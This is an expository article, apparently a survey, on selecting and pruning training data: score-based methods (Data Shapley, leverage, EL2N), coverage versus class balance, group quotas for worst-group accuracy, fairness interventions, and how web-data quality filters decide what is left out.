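Leverage measures how different an example is from the rest, and it doesn't need labels. *Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees* (2014) defines a version of it as the example's diagonal entry in K(K + nλI)⁻¹, where K is the matrix of similarities between examples, n is the number of examples, I is the identity matrix and λ is a smoothing constant. If an example belongs to a set of m exact copies and resembles nothing else, its leverage is 1/(m + nλ), so all the copies have the same score, and adding more copies lowers it.

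### What a fixed score leaves out

These scores are usually fixed before selection starts, so they cannot reflect diminishing returns as the selection grows. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three data owners and a test set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C.

In both cases, three owners have data from sources A, B and C. In the first, each owner has data from a different source, so any two owners together achieve two thirds of the maximum performance. In the second, owners 1 and 2 each have data from both A and B, and owner 3 has data from C. Owners 1 and 2 together still achieve two thirds, but owners 1 and 3 achieve the maximum.

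Every owner's Data Shapley score is one third in both cases. In the second case, owner 1 adds two thirds by joining before owner 2 and nothing by joining after, which averages to one third. A buyer cannot use these scores to decide which pair to choose. Wang and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how examples combine, comparing two training sets by their Shapley scores alone can be no better than guessing.

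### How many kinds the top scores cover

Bai and Zhi use a simple model to calculate how much ignoring duplicates increases the error. The pool contains r kinds of example, with m examples of each. One example of a kind teaches the learner everything about that kind, and each missing kind adds ρ to the error. A new example is therefore worth ρ if its kind is missing from the selection and nothing otherwise.

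If m is at least 2, every leave-one-out score is zero, because removing one example never removes a whole kind. An example's Data Shapley score is ρ times the chance that it comes first among its kind in a random order, which is ρ/m. Any other symmetric score (one that treats interchangeable examples alike) is also the same for every example in the pool. Top-k selection then has to break ties at random.

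In a large pool, each random pick misses a given kind with probability 1 − 1/r, and all k picks miss it with probability (1 − 1/r)^k. Adding up the chances of including each of the r kinds gives

expected number of kinds covered = r × (1 − (1 − 1/r)^k).

A greedy selector that accounts for the items already chosen picks a new kind each time until none is left, so it covers min(k, r) kinds. Using fixed scores adds error equal to ρ times the difference between the two numbers.

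With ten kinds and ten places, the chance of missing a given kind is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Top-k selection therefore covers about 6.5 kinds on average, while the greedy selector covers all ten.

| Places, with ten kinds | Kinds covered by top-k | Kinds covered by greedy selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 10 | 1.2 |
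| 30 | 9.6 | 10 | 0.4 |

The difference is greatest when there are just enough places for one example of each kind. With fewer places, random picks seldom repeat a kind, and with many more, they cover nearly every kind. Top-k selection covers slightly more kinds in a small pool, because each pick leaves fewer examples of the same kind to pick again. With ten kinds and five examples of each, ten picks cover about 6.9 kinds.

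The model rests on four simplifying assumptions: one example is enough to learn a kind, examples of the same kind are interchangeable, all kinds are equally common and equally bad to miss, and the correct answer depends only on the kind. Bai and Zhi do not claim that any of these holds exactly for real data.

### When the scores favor one kind

Real scores seldom tie, but small differences between groups can make top-k selection worse. Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues show this in *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026). Suppose there are ten places to fill and eleven groups, each with ten copies of one example. Covering the first group is worth 1, and covering any other is worth 0.99. Each copy in the first group then has a Data Shapley score of 0.1, and every other copy has a score of 0.099.

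| Selection | Total of the scores | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten scores, all from the first group | 1 | 1 |
| One example from each of ten groups, including the first | 0.991 | 9.91 |

The balanced selection has a price of fairness of 0.9% in total score, but its actual value is almost ten times that of the top-scoring selection. Each of the ten copies is scored at a tenth of the first group's value, although nine of them add nothing. The best unconstrained selection by actual value already takes one example from each of ten groups, so limiting each group to one place loses no value. An apparent trade-off between balance and value can therefore come entirely from using scores fixed in advance.

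Choosing examples at random in proportion to their Shapley scores does not solve the problem. Patel and colleagues construct a case in which choosing k examples this way achieves at most 3/k of the best value, or 3% when k is 100. Top-k selection is more reliable when examples are less redundant. If every example keeps at least half its standalone value when added after the rest of the pool, choosing the top leave-one-out scores gives at least 39% of the best value, and choosing the top Shapley scores gives at least 22%. Patel and colleagues advise removing duplicates and making sure the data covers the relevant cases before using scores.

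Selecting by score can also improve coverage when kinds differ in size. Suppose nine kinds have one example each, a tenth has 91, and the penalty for missing a kind is the same for all ten. The nine rare examples each have a Shapley score of ρ, and the others each have a score of ρ/91. Selecting the nine top-scoring examples covers nine kinds, while selecting nine at random covers 1.8 on average. But if the penalty is proportional to the kind's size, as it roughly is when the measure is average accuracy, all 100 examples score the same, because a larger kind's penalty is divided among proportionally more examples.

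Rare classes can score lower than common ones. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, examined records of climate simulations, 91.3% of which had succeeded. Two versions of Data Shapley gave the failures lower scores, probably because a model that always predicts success is already right about 91% of the time, so examples of failure can add little accuracy. Across nine datasets, removing the lowest-scoring 20% of examples usually made the class balance worse.

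### Testing the formula

Bai and Zhi first tested their prediction on artificial data with ten classes. They trained ridge regression, a simple linear method, on ten examples. Prototypicality, one of the scores they tested, measures how close an example is to the average of its class.

| Selection of ten examples | Classes covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top Data Shapley scores | 6.0 | 61.5% |
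| Top prototypicality scores | 6.5 | 63.7% |
| Top leverage scores | 6.7 | 60.0% |
| Greedy coverage | 9.7 | 89.5% |

Selecting by each of the three scores gave close to the predicted 6.5 classes, and none was much more accurate than random selection, which reached 60.1%. Leave-one-out reached only 26.3%. Leave-one-out scores all tie at zero in the model, so tiny differences must have decided the ranking here, apparently favoring a few classes.

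Greedy coverage lost its advantage when many examples could be selected. With 50 examples, selecting those with the highest prototypicality scores achieved 95.1%, against 94.2% for greedy coverage. The advantage also depended on redundancy within classes. As the researchers added noise that made members of the same class less alike, greedy coverage's lead over leverage fell from 35 percentage points to almost nothing.

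### Balancing the same scores by class

The main tests used photographs. A pretrained image model converted each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and ridge regression learned to classify pictures from these numbers. Each pool had up to 5,000 pictures. The number of places equaled the number of classes, so balancing by class meant taking the highest-scoring picture from each class. This is the equal-shares rule with a floor and ceiling of one.

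| Selection | CIFAR-10 (10 places) | Oxford Pets (37) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Flowers-102 (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.6% | 47.9% |
| Top prototypicality scores | 35.3% | 18.7% | 23.1% | 10.0% |
| Random, one per class | 67.2% | 60.6% | 34.8% | 76.2% |
| Top prototypicality score in each class | 85.1% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 85.2% |
| Greedy coverage | 75.9% | 67.1% | 39.4% | 68.1% |

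Balancing by class cannot increase the total prototypicality score, but it improved accuracy by 24 to 75 percentage points. Selecting the top scores without balancing did worst on Flowers-102, where it covered about 10 of the 102 kinds of flower. Random selection covered about 59, almost exactly what the formula predicts from the class sizes.

The scores were still useful within each class. On CIFAR-10, balancing a random selection raised accuracy by 12 points, and choosing the most typical picture in each class added another 18. But some scores did worse than random selection within each class. For example, choosing the picture with the highest leverage gave 62.0% accuracy.

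Class balance beat greedy coverage with some scores but not with others. In a separate test using a fast form of Data Shapley, balancing raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.3% to 68.2%, but greedy coverage reached 77.9%. Class balance had one advantage in this comparison, because it uses the label of every picture in the pool, while greedy coverage uses no labels.

The methods ranked in the same order when Bai and Zhi fine-tuned the image model itself on 100 CIFAR-100 pictures. Accuracy was 20.1% with the top leverage scores, 25.3% with random selection, 38.0% with greedy coverage and 48.8% with balanced prototypicality. The methods also ranked in this order on posts from 20 online newsgroups.

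### Coverage without labels

When the pool has no labels, the selector can use greedy coverage. Bai and Zhi measure coverage by adding up each pool picture's similarity to the closest selected picture. Typicality, another score that needs no labels, measures how close a picture is to the pool's average.

| Selection, with as many places as classes | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|---|
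| Random | 27.4% | 17.5% | 49.0% |
| Top leverage scores | 17.5% | 12.9% | 37.5% |
| Top typicality scores | 22.4% | 6.3% | 22.4% |
| Greedy coverage | 40.5% | 25.4% | 68.6% |

Greedy coverage was 8 to 20 points more accurate than random selection. Its lead shrank as the number of places grew, falling from 13 points to 6 on CIFAR-100 when the number quadrupled.

Another test compared two ways of choosing pictures from CIFAR-100 using the same score, which estimates how much knowing one picture's label would reduce uncertainty about the labels of the others. Calculating the scores once and taking the top 100 pictures gave 21.6% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for random selection. Recalculating the scores after each choice gave 41.1%.

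### When labels are too broad

Balancing by label helps less when each label covers several distinct kinds of items. CIFAR-100's 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader categories. Bai and Zhi gave the selector only these broad labels and asked for 100 pictures, five from each category. They then tested whether the learner could recognize the original 100 classes.

| Selection | Original classes covered | Accuracy |
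|---|---|---|
| Top prototypicality scores in each category | 57 | 24.0% |
| Random within each category | 68 | 26.6% |
| Greedy coverage, ignoring labels | 80 | 39.2% |
| Greedy coverage within each category | 83 | 41.9% |
| One per original class, using the hidden labels | 100 | 47.4% |

Equal shares guaranteed five pictures per category, but choosing the top-scoring pictures in each category produced sets of similar pictures. Using greedy coverage within each category instead kept the shares equal and raised accuracy from 24.0% to 41.9%.

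Covering more classes did not by itself ensure high accuracy. Repeatedly choosing the picture within a category that was farthest from those already selected covered 73 classes but gave only 25.1% accuracy, because the chosen pictures were unusual and represented their classes poorly.

### When the representation hides the groups

Greedy coverage can balance only the differences that the representation captures. The Waterbirds dataset, made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, tests whether a model can tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that 95% of the training pictures of each type have the matching background. A model can therefore do well on most pictures by recognizing water or land instead of the bird.

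The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, according to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), which introduced the dataset. A random selection of 20 pictures has about a one in five chance of including any of them.

Bai and Zhi selected 20 pictures and measured the model's accuracy on its worst group.

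| Selection of 20 pictures | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two coverage methods | 21–23% |
| Random | 36% |
| Balanced by bird type | 43% |
| Balanced across all four groups | 67% |

The image model's representation grouped the pictures mainly by background, so greedy coverage chose pictures from the two large groups. Even with 100 picks, it covered only about two of the four groups. The coverage methods also tended to pick unusual pictures instead of good examples of the small groups.

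Balancing by bird type did better, but it didn't control the backgrounds. A balanced selection could still contain ten waterbirds on water and ten landbirds on land, and these examples wouldn't show whether the bird or the background matters. The best result required labels for all four groups, which developers often don't have. Bai and Zhi advise checking directly that the selection includes the relevant groups, instead of relying on a diversity measure to keep minorities represented.

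### When some of the data is bad

Greedy coverage also fails when examples are unusual because they are wrong. Bai and Zhi replaced 30% of a CIFAR-100 pool with corrupted examples that had strange representations and random labels, then selected 100 examples without using the labels.

| Selection of 100 examples | Corrupted examples selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34% | 15.6% |
| Top typicality scores | 0% | 22.6% |
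| Farthest from those already selected | 99% | 1.1% |
| Greedy coverage | 97% | 1.1% |
| Greedy coverage within the more typical half | 0% | 38.7% |

Both coverage methods were about as accurate as guessing, which would be right 1% of the time with 100 classes. They picked corrupted examples because each one looked like a kind of picture the selection lacked. Selecting by typicality avoided the corrupted examples but picked too many similar pictures. Using typicality to discard half the pool and then applying greedy coverage solved both problems, with accuracy close to the 40.5% that greedy coverage achieved on clean data.

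Typicality was an ideal filter for this test because the researchers had made the corrupted examples atypical. But genuine pictures of a rare kind may also be far from the average, and the same filter would discard them before coverage is considered. A filter that detects mislabeled examples in some other way might be safer.

Data Shapley is one candidate, since it is better at excluding bad examples than at choosing among good ones. Wang and colleagues prove that selecting the examples with the highest Shapley scores gives the best possible subset if replacing a bad example with a clean one never hurts the model and the subset has as many places as there are clean examples. They also tested this on several datasets with some labels reversed. Selecting the top scores did about as well as random selection on clean data, but matched or beat the best of 50,000 random selections when many labels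 were wrong.

### Balance or cover

Bai and Zhi turn their results into a rule for choosing a method before training a model:

1. If the pool has no labels, use greedy coverage.
2. If it has labels, sort the examples by their representations into as many clusters as there are labels. Measure how well the clusters match the labels, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
3. If the match is above 0.45, give each label an equal number of places and take the best-scoring examples within it.
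4. Otherwise, use greedy coverage within each label.

The rule assumes that the developer has already removed bad data. It selected class balance for all five standard photo datasets, where the match ranged from 0.55 to 0.86, and class balance was the best method there.

The rule wrongly recommended balancing by category instead of greedy coverage within each category for CIFAR-100's broad categories, because the match was 0.466, just above the threshold. Any threshold from 0.47 to 0.54 would have avoided the mistake, but Bai and Zhi kept the one they had set in advance. They advise trying both methods when the match is close to the threshold.

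For Waterbirds, the match with bird type reached 0.67, even though the representation grouped pictures largely by background. Background and bird type agree in 95% of the training pictures, so clusters based on one will also match the other. The match with the four true groups was only 0.40, but calculating it requires the missing group labels.

The rule therefore selected class balance whenever labels were available, so these tests never showed it correctly rejecting a set of labels. There is stronger evidence for using greedy coverage when there are no labels, as the rule recommends, and for the broader finding that a developer who can select only a few examples should not simply take those with the top scores.

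Bai and Zhi also checked the assumption that the correct answer depends only on an example's kind. Grouping pictures by their representations explained between 46% and 74% of the variation in the learner's predictions, so the assumption was only partly true. But when a selection left out a class, the learner recognized at most 5% of that class's test pictures, which is close to the total loss they assumed in their model.

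## Pruning training data with group quotas: average against worst-group accuracy

Data pruning means training a model on only part of a dataset to save computing time. Developers often keep a large part, such as half of 50,000 pictures, whereas Bai and Zhi mostly kept about one picture per class. The developer hopes to drop examples the model would learn little from, so that average accuracy stays close to what the full dataset would give.

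Most methods train a preliminary model on all the data, score each example by its difficulty for that model, and keep the highest scores. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DRoP*, compared several such scores:

- EL2N measures the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With three classes, a prediction of 90%, 5% and 5% scores 0.12 if the first class is correct, while 40%, 50% and 10% scores 0.79.
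- GraNd measures how strongly the example's error would change the model's parameters.
- Forgetting counts how often the model gets the example right during training and later gets it wrong.
- Dynamic Uncertainty measures how much the predicted probability of the correct class fluctuates during training.

### How pruning can remove whole classes

These scores rank examples from all classes in one list, so no class is guaranteed a minimum number of examples. On CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty gave arguably the best average accuracy of the scores tested, but very low accuracy on the worst class. When it kept a tenth of CIFAR-100, some classes had no pictures left. It pruned most heavily from the classes that were already hardest for the model.

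Average accuracy barely changes when accuracy on a single class collapses. The worst class in CIFAR-100 has an accuracy of about 36% after training on all the data. If it fell to zero, the average over all 100 classes would drop by only about 0.36 percentage points.

Pruning by other scores can lower both average and worst-group accuracy. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small images, keeping the top 30% by GraNd gave an average accuracy of 30.4% and a worst-class accuracy of 1.0%, compared with 47.8% and 8.7% for a random 30%. *UNSEEN* (2025) found that accuracy gaps between classes grew rapidly as more data was pruned using a score based on the model's uncertainty.

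### Setting quotas from error

DRoP gives each class a quota that depends on the preliminary model's error. If the model classifies a fraction r_k of class k correctly on held-out data, the fraction of that class to keep is

d_k = d × (1 − r_k) / Z,

where d is the fraction of the whole dataset to keep and Z is the average error, weighted by class size. A class with twice the average error therefore keeps twice the overall fraction.

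Suppose there are three classes of 1,000 pictures, with errors of 5%, 20% and 35%. The average error is 20%.

| Class error | Quota when keeping 50% | Formula when keeping 80% | Final quota when keeping 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 125 | 200 | 400 |
| 20% | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 35% | 875 | 1,400 | 1,000 |

In the 80% case, the formula assigns 1,400 pictures to a class that has only 1,000. DRoP keeps all 1,000 and divides the other 400 between the remaining classes in proportion to their errors, adding 320 to the middle class and 80 to the easiest. This puts the middle class 120 over its limit, so DRoP moves those 120 to the easiest class.

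In the 50% case, equal shares would keep 500 pictures from every class. DRoP instead deliberately unbalances a balanced dataset, because some classes need more examples than others. It fills each class's quota at random.

### Why the choice within a class is random

Vysogorets and colleagues justify the random choice with a simple model. Two equally sized classes each follow a bell curve on a single measurement. The easy class has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the hard class has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A classifier assigns everything above a cut-off to the hard class.

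A cut-off of −0.17 makes the fewest mistakes overall, misclassifying 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. Moving it to −0.33 makes both error rates 9.1% and raises the average error only from 8.5% to 9.1%. A classifier that minimizes mistakes will choose −0.33 if the training set has two hard examples for every easy one, chosen at random within each class.

If the developer instead drops every example within 0.5 of its class's mean, because typical examples may add little to training, this removes 68% of the easy class and 38% of the hard one. That leaves almost exactly the desired one-to-two ratio. But accuracy on the hard class doesn't improve, because the pruning removes nothing near the cut-off and so the best cut-off stays at −0.17.

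DRoP's quotas only approximate the ideal ratio. In this example, they would keep about 0.4 easy examples for each hard one, which moves the cut-off too far. The error rates become 11.1% for the easy class and 8.2% for the hard one, so the worst-class error falls by only one percentage point.

### What the quotas gained and cost

The table gives average accuracy, then worst-class accuracy, for models trained on half of each dataset.

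| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 92.8% / 84.8% | 70.0% / 35.8% | 61.6% / 17.8% |
| Random half | 89.6% / 80.1% | 64.8% / 30.1% | 53.6% / 10.0% |
| Top half by GraNd | 91.9% / 83.6% | 58.5% / 31.7% | 48.7% / 12.4% |
| Top half by Forgetting | 91.5% / 84.2% | 65.2% / 34.0% | 48.1% / 9.5% |
| Error quotas, random within class | 89.5% / 85.9% | 63.7% / 45.3% | 51.3% / 20.0% |

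Compared with training on a random half of the data, the quotas lowered average accuracy by at most 2.3 points and raised worst-class accuracy by 6 to 15 points. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy with the quotas was 6.3 points lower than with the full dataset, but training on a random half also lowered it by 5.2 points.

Choosing examples at random within each class mattered as much as the quotas. Filling the same quotas on CIFAR-100 with the examples that had the highest GraNd scores gave 55.9% average accuracy and 30.1% worst-class accuracy. The worst-class figure was no better than that from keeping a random half of the data.

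The gain over the full dataset depended on how much data remained. When the researchers kept only 30%, worst-class accuracy was lower than with the full data on all three datasets, though still well above what a random 30% gave. Keeping 80% of TinyImageNet brought no gain either.

Worst-class figures are also noisy. The researchers reserved half of each test set to measure the errors that determine the quotas, which leaves about 50 test pictures per class on CIFAR-100 and 25 on TinyImageNet. One picture therefore changes a class's accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-100 and four on TinyImageNet. Even averaged over three runs, the 2.2-point gain over training on the full TinyImageNet is weak evidence, but the 9.5-point gain on CIFAR-100 is more convincing.

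A developer who can train on all the data has other ways to raise worst-class accuracy. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, giving more weight to mistakes on weak classes raised it by 5.7 points. Using a much larger model raised it by almost 10 points and average accuracy by 4, and error quotas still helped that model.

### Subgroups that the labels do not record

Class quotas do not guarantee places for subgroups within a class, such as waterbirds photographed on land. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers ten datasets in which a misleading clue, such as the background, usually matches the correct label.

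They kept equal proportions of each class as far as the data allowed. The table shows worst-group accuracy for half of the datasets after training on 40% of the examples. The last column uses subgroup labels that developers normally lack.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest by EL2N | Easiest by EL2N | Equal subgroups, random within each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
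| MetaShift (photos) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| CelebA (celebrities' hair) | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |

The hardest examples often contradict the clue, so keeping them can preserve examples from small subgroups without the need for subgroup labels. Keeping the hardest examples beat random selection on six of the ten datasets, tied on one and lost on three. Keeping equal numbers from each subgroup beat random selection on seven and lost on three, although the researchers describe that selection as an upper bound.

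Keeping the hardest examples works badly when the selection is small. The advantage over random selection disappeared when less than about 10% of the data was kept on Waterbirds, and less than about 40% on MetaShift and CivilComments. Many of the very hardest examples have wrong labels or are too unusual to be useful, and a small selection consists largely of these. Excluding the hardest 3% raised worst-group accuracy in some of the worst cases.

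Easy examples pose a different risk, because a developer might choose them for their average accuracy. In very small selections, that accuracy was often higher than with hard examples, but worst-group accuracy stayed well below that of random selection because the misleading clue matches the label in most easy examples.

Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the subgroups and took the hardest examples within each. This worked no better than random choice, and sometimes worse, which is consistent with the DRoP tests.

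Scores based on an example's distance from the center of a cluster carried less risk of strengthening the clue. The measure of strength is the highest ratio of the clue's frequency within a class to its frequency in the whole selection. On one set of car pictures, a random tenth of the data had a ratio of 1.92. Selecting by EL2N gave ratios from 1.54 to 2.0, depending on whether hard or easy examples were chosen. A cluster-based score always gave about 1.92, so this kind of score leaves an existing imbalance roughly unchanged.

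### When the extra data comes from another hospital

Pruning changes the mix of examples within one dataset. A hospital with few Black patients in its records may instead have to add data from elsewhere. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) tested whether this helps, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals.

For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 patients, tested it on 400, and then added 1,000 patients from another hospital. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added data. Figures in parentheses include calibration, which adjusts predicted risks to match how often the outcome occurs.

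| Patients | Best addition | Median addition | Worst addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 (+3.4) | +0.6 (+1.5) | −4.1 (−5.9) |
| White | +2.3 (+2.8) | +0.7 (+2.2) | −3.4 (+1.2) |
| Other | +6.1 (+8.7) | +1.2 (+0.1) | −3.4 (−13.0) |

Increasing a subgroup's share of the training data had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy for that subgroup. Adding only members of the subgroup did not reliably help either, and larger additions were not consistently better. Choosing hospitals by how similar their patients in that subgroup looked did not predict the result.

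Hospitals differ in their patients' death rates as well as their ethnic mix. Suppose 10% of a subgroup's patients die at the target hospital, but a model trained partly on sicker patients predicts death for 25%. At least 15% of its predictions for the subgroup must be wrong, so its accuracy there cannot exceed 85%, however well the training data represents the subgroup. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise when added data brought predicted and actual rates closer together.

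That relationship is partly arithmetic, since the gap in rates limits accuracy by definition. Using it to choose a hospital also requires outcome records for the subgroup at the target hospital. Calibration is not a dependable substitute. The researchers report that combining calibration with added data improves the worst cases, but their figures show this only for White patients.

Small subgroups also make any benefit hard to detect. At two of the 12 hospitals, fewer than 2% of patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would include about six or seven. In a second dataset, from a Boston hospital, adding emergency patients to an urgent-care model lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, even though the emergency group had a much higher share of Black patients. But the urgent-care records included only 17 Black patients, so the drop is equivalent to less than one person. The study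 therefore provides some evidence that balancing can fail, but weaker evidence of how often.

### When the labels are biased

Quotas cannot correct wrong labels, because a group can have its full share of examples and still have too many mislabeled ones. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, give each example a weight between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or dropping it. They learn the weights using a small reference set whose labels are free of group bias.

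The Fair-BADS method keeps 20 versions of the model and the weights for each group. It repeatedly adjusts them to fit the weighted training data and the reference set, while pulling all the groups' versions toward a shared center. This stops one group's patterns from dominating, but the method does not guarantee any group a set number of examples.

The researchers tested Fair-BADS on three collections of face photos, corrupting the gender labels at rates that differed by group. The table compares ordinary training with one version of Fair-BADS at the higher level of corruption. The prediction gap is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts a particular gender. The opportunity gap is the difference in how often it correctly identifies people of that gender. Both are in percentage points.

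| Dataset | Accuracy | Prediction gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 77.0% → 78.7% | 25.2 → 21.9 | 29.1 → 30.9 |
| LFW-A | 82.1% → 85.9% | 27.3 → 16.2 | 19.2 → 5.2 |
| FairFace | 65.6% → 66.2% | 39.2 → 34.1 | 40.2 → 35.0 |

Accuracy rose in all three cases, so there was no trade-off between fairness and accuracy here. As with the Rooney Rule, correcting a biased measurement can improve both fairness and quality. However, LFW-A, which had the large gain, groups people by whether they wear heavy makeup, not by a demographic trait. On UTKFace, where the groups are racial, the opportunity gap grew slightly, though by less than the variation between runs.

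The clean reference set may be hard to obtain. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with another model's predictions, accuracy on LFW-A was 84.7% and the opportunity gap was 9.5 points. That still beat ordinary training, but both results were worse than with clean labels.

### Building examples instead of choosing them

A coreset is a small set of examples, often weighted, that stands in for a larger dataset. Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Wasserstein Coresets*, build one from artificial records by minimizing the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn the original data into the weighted artificial set.

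Their fairness rule limits outcomes instead of group sizes. For every group, the weighted share of records with a given outcome must be within a fraction ε of a target. If the target loan approval rate is 30% and ε is 0.1, each group's rate must be between 27% and 33%. The algorithm alternates between assigning original records to artificial ones, subject to this rule, and moving each artificial record to the center of those assigned to it. Without the rule, this is essentially k-means, a standard clustering method.

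Xiong and colleagues report that, on four datasets including census and credit records, their method gave equal or better combinations of accuracy and fairness than other ways of summarizing the data. Group disparity was 53% lower on average, or 18% lower when the other methods also received a fairness correction.

The loss of accuracy was clearer when they gave GPT-4, a 2023 language model, 16 artificial records as examples and asked it to classify people in the census data. Compared with ordinary balanced examples, disparity between men and women fell from 0.33 to 0.27, but accuracy fell from 74.4% to 65.2%. The rule equalizes how often each group receives a given prediction, which does not make the predictions more accurate for anyone.

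Balancing group sizes may not be enough for artificial data either. In *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026) show that accuracy gaps can persist after balancing because the features that predict the answer differ between groups. Because averaging over everyone lets the majority's patterns dominate, they build the artificial set around a center that is equally close to every group. They report smaller gaps on seven benchmarks, with accuracy preserved or improved.

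### When quotas cost average accuracy

The effect of quotas on average accuracy depends partly on how much weight each group gets in the average. Suppose a bird classifier is 98% accurate on pictures with the usual background and 60% accurate on the rest, and quotas change these figures to 88% and 82%. If 95% of pictures have the usual background, as in the Waterbirds training data, average accuracy falls from 96.1% to 87.7%. If only half do, it rises from 79% to 85%.

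DRoP's test on Waterbirds used quotas for all four combinations of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy improved greatly. Average accuracy fell sharply when 40% of the data or less was kept, but only when the average weighted groups by their share of the training set. Which average is appropriate depends on where people will use the model.

Quotas tend to reduce accuracy least when the full dataset has many redundant examples from large groups. *RCAP* (2026) tests a method that accounts for class and changes the selection during training. On ImageNet, Waterbirds and CelebA, the method had higher worst-group accuracy than training on all the data, even after pruning 90% of it. *RCAP* attributes this to imbalance in the original data, since heavy pruning removes mostly majority examples. Two methods that, like DRoP, select examples once before training also did well on some unbalanced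 datasets but failed completely on ImageNet's worst group.

Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues, in *FairCore*, report a similar result for text in several languages. Keeping 10% of the data with their group-aware method raised worst-group accuracy by up to 14.2 points over random sampling, without a statistically significant loss of average accuracy. With five runs per method, a small loss could have gone undetected. For 3D data with severe class imbalance, *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) argues that some choices improve both overall accuracy and average accuracy across classes, and that developers face a trade-off between the two only after making those choices.

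Setting quotas for one set of groups doesn't ensure good accuracy for other groups. Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the classes in all their Waterbirds selections, yet worst-group accuracy still ranged from 30% to 83%. A developer who wants a model to work for a demographic group or a hidden subgroup therefore has to measure accuracy for that group, which requires at least some test examples with group labels.

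## Filtering web data by quality score: who is left out

Training data for language and image models usually starts as billions of web pages with no group labels. Developers cut it down with a quality filter, which scores every item and drops those below a threshold. With a labeled dataset, they could count what each class loses. But few developers record who wrote a web page or where it came from, so a filter can remove much of a group's material without anyone noticing.

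### How the filters score a page

One early filter relied on engagement. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. The dataset, WebText, excluded any page that nobody had linked to on Reddit.

Later developers trained classifiers that can score any page. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual recipe:

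1. Collect a small reference set of good text, such as Wikipedia articles or well-written answers, and an equal number of ordinary web pages.
2. Convert each document into a vector and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.
3. Score every page in the pool by how likely the classifier thinks it is to come from the reference set.
4. Keep the top-scoring fraction.

In a common variation, a large language model grades a sample of pages and a small model learns to imitate the grades. The FineWeb-Edu dataset uses grades for educational value, according to *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025). Developers train current models on such datasets. *Apertus* (2025), for instance, describes an open language model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu and two other web collections filtered by classifiers.

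The usual score for captioned pictures is the similarity between picture and caption as measured by CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with English text. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) lists the cut-offs. The LAION-400M dataset kept pairs that scored at least 0.3, and the English part of LAION-5B used 0.28. DataComp, a benchmark for dataset builders, kept the top 30% of a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, which meant a cut-off of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with another.

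Filtering by a single threshold is the same as top-k selection. Keeping every DataComp pair above the cut-off selects the 3.84 billion highest-scoring pairs, with no minimum number from any group.

### What a reference set rewards

Nait Saada and colleagues work out what a perfect classifier would compute. If p_ref(x) is how common a page like x is in the reference set and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web, then

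score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)).

Suppose news makes up 20% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while online shops make up 1% of the reference set and 10% of the web. A classifier that used only the topic would give every news page a score of 0.8 and every shop page 0.09, however well each was written. A group therefore loses places in the filtered data whenever it is rarer in the reference set than on the web. This resembles the bias factor in the Rooney Rule model, except that here the developer introduces the bias by choosing the reference set.

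Length can have the same effect. When Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a collection of questions and answers, as the reference set, the classifier gave higher scores to shorter texts, because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages. Changing the lengths in the reference set removed the bias only when the researchers also drew shorter web pages for the other class, so that length no longer separated the two classes. Using KnowledgePile as the reference set did not produce the bias.

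Two widely used quality filters favor documents of different lengths. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that documents averaged about 3,500 characters in a random sample, 2,500 among those selected by the classifier behind the DCLM dataset, and 5,100 among those selected by FineWeb-Edu's. Since both filters are meant to select for quality, at least one must be selecting for something else.

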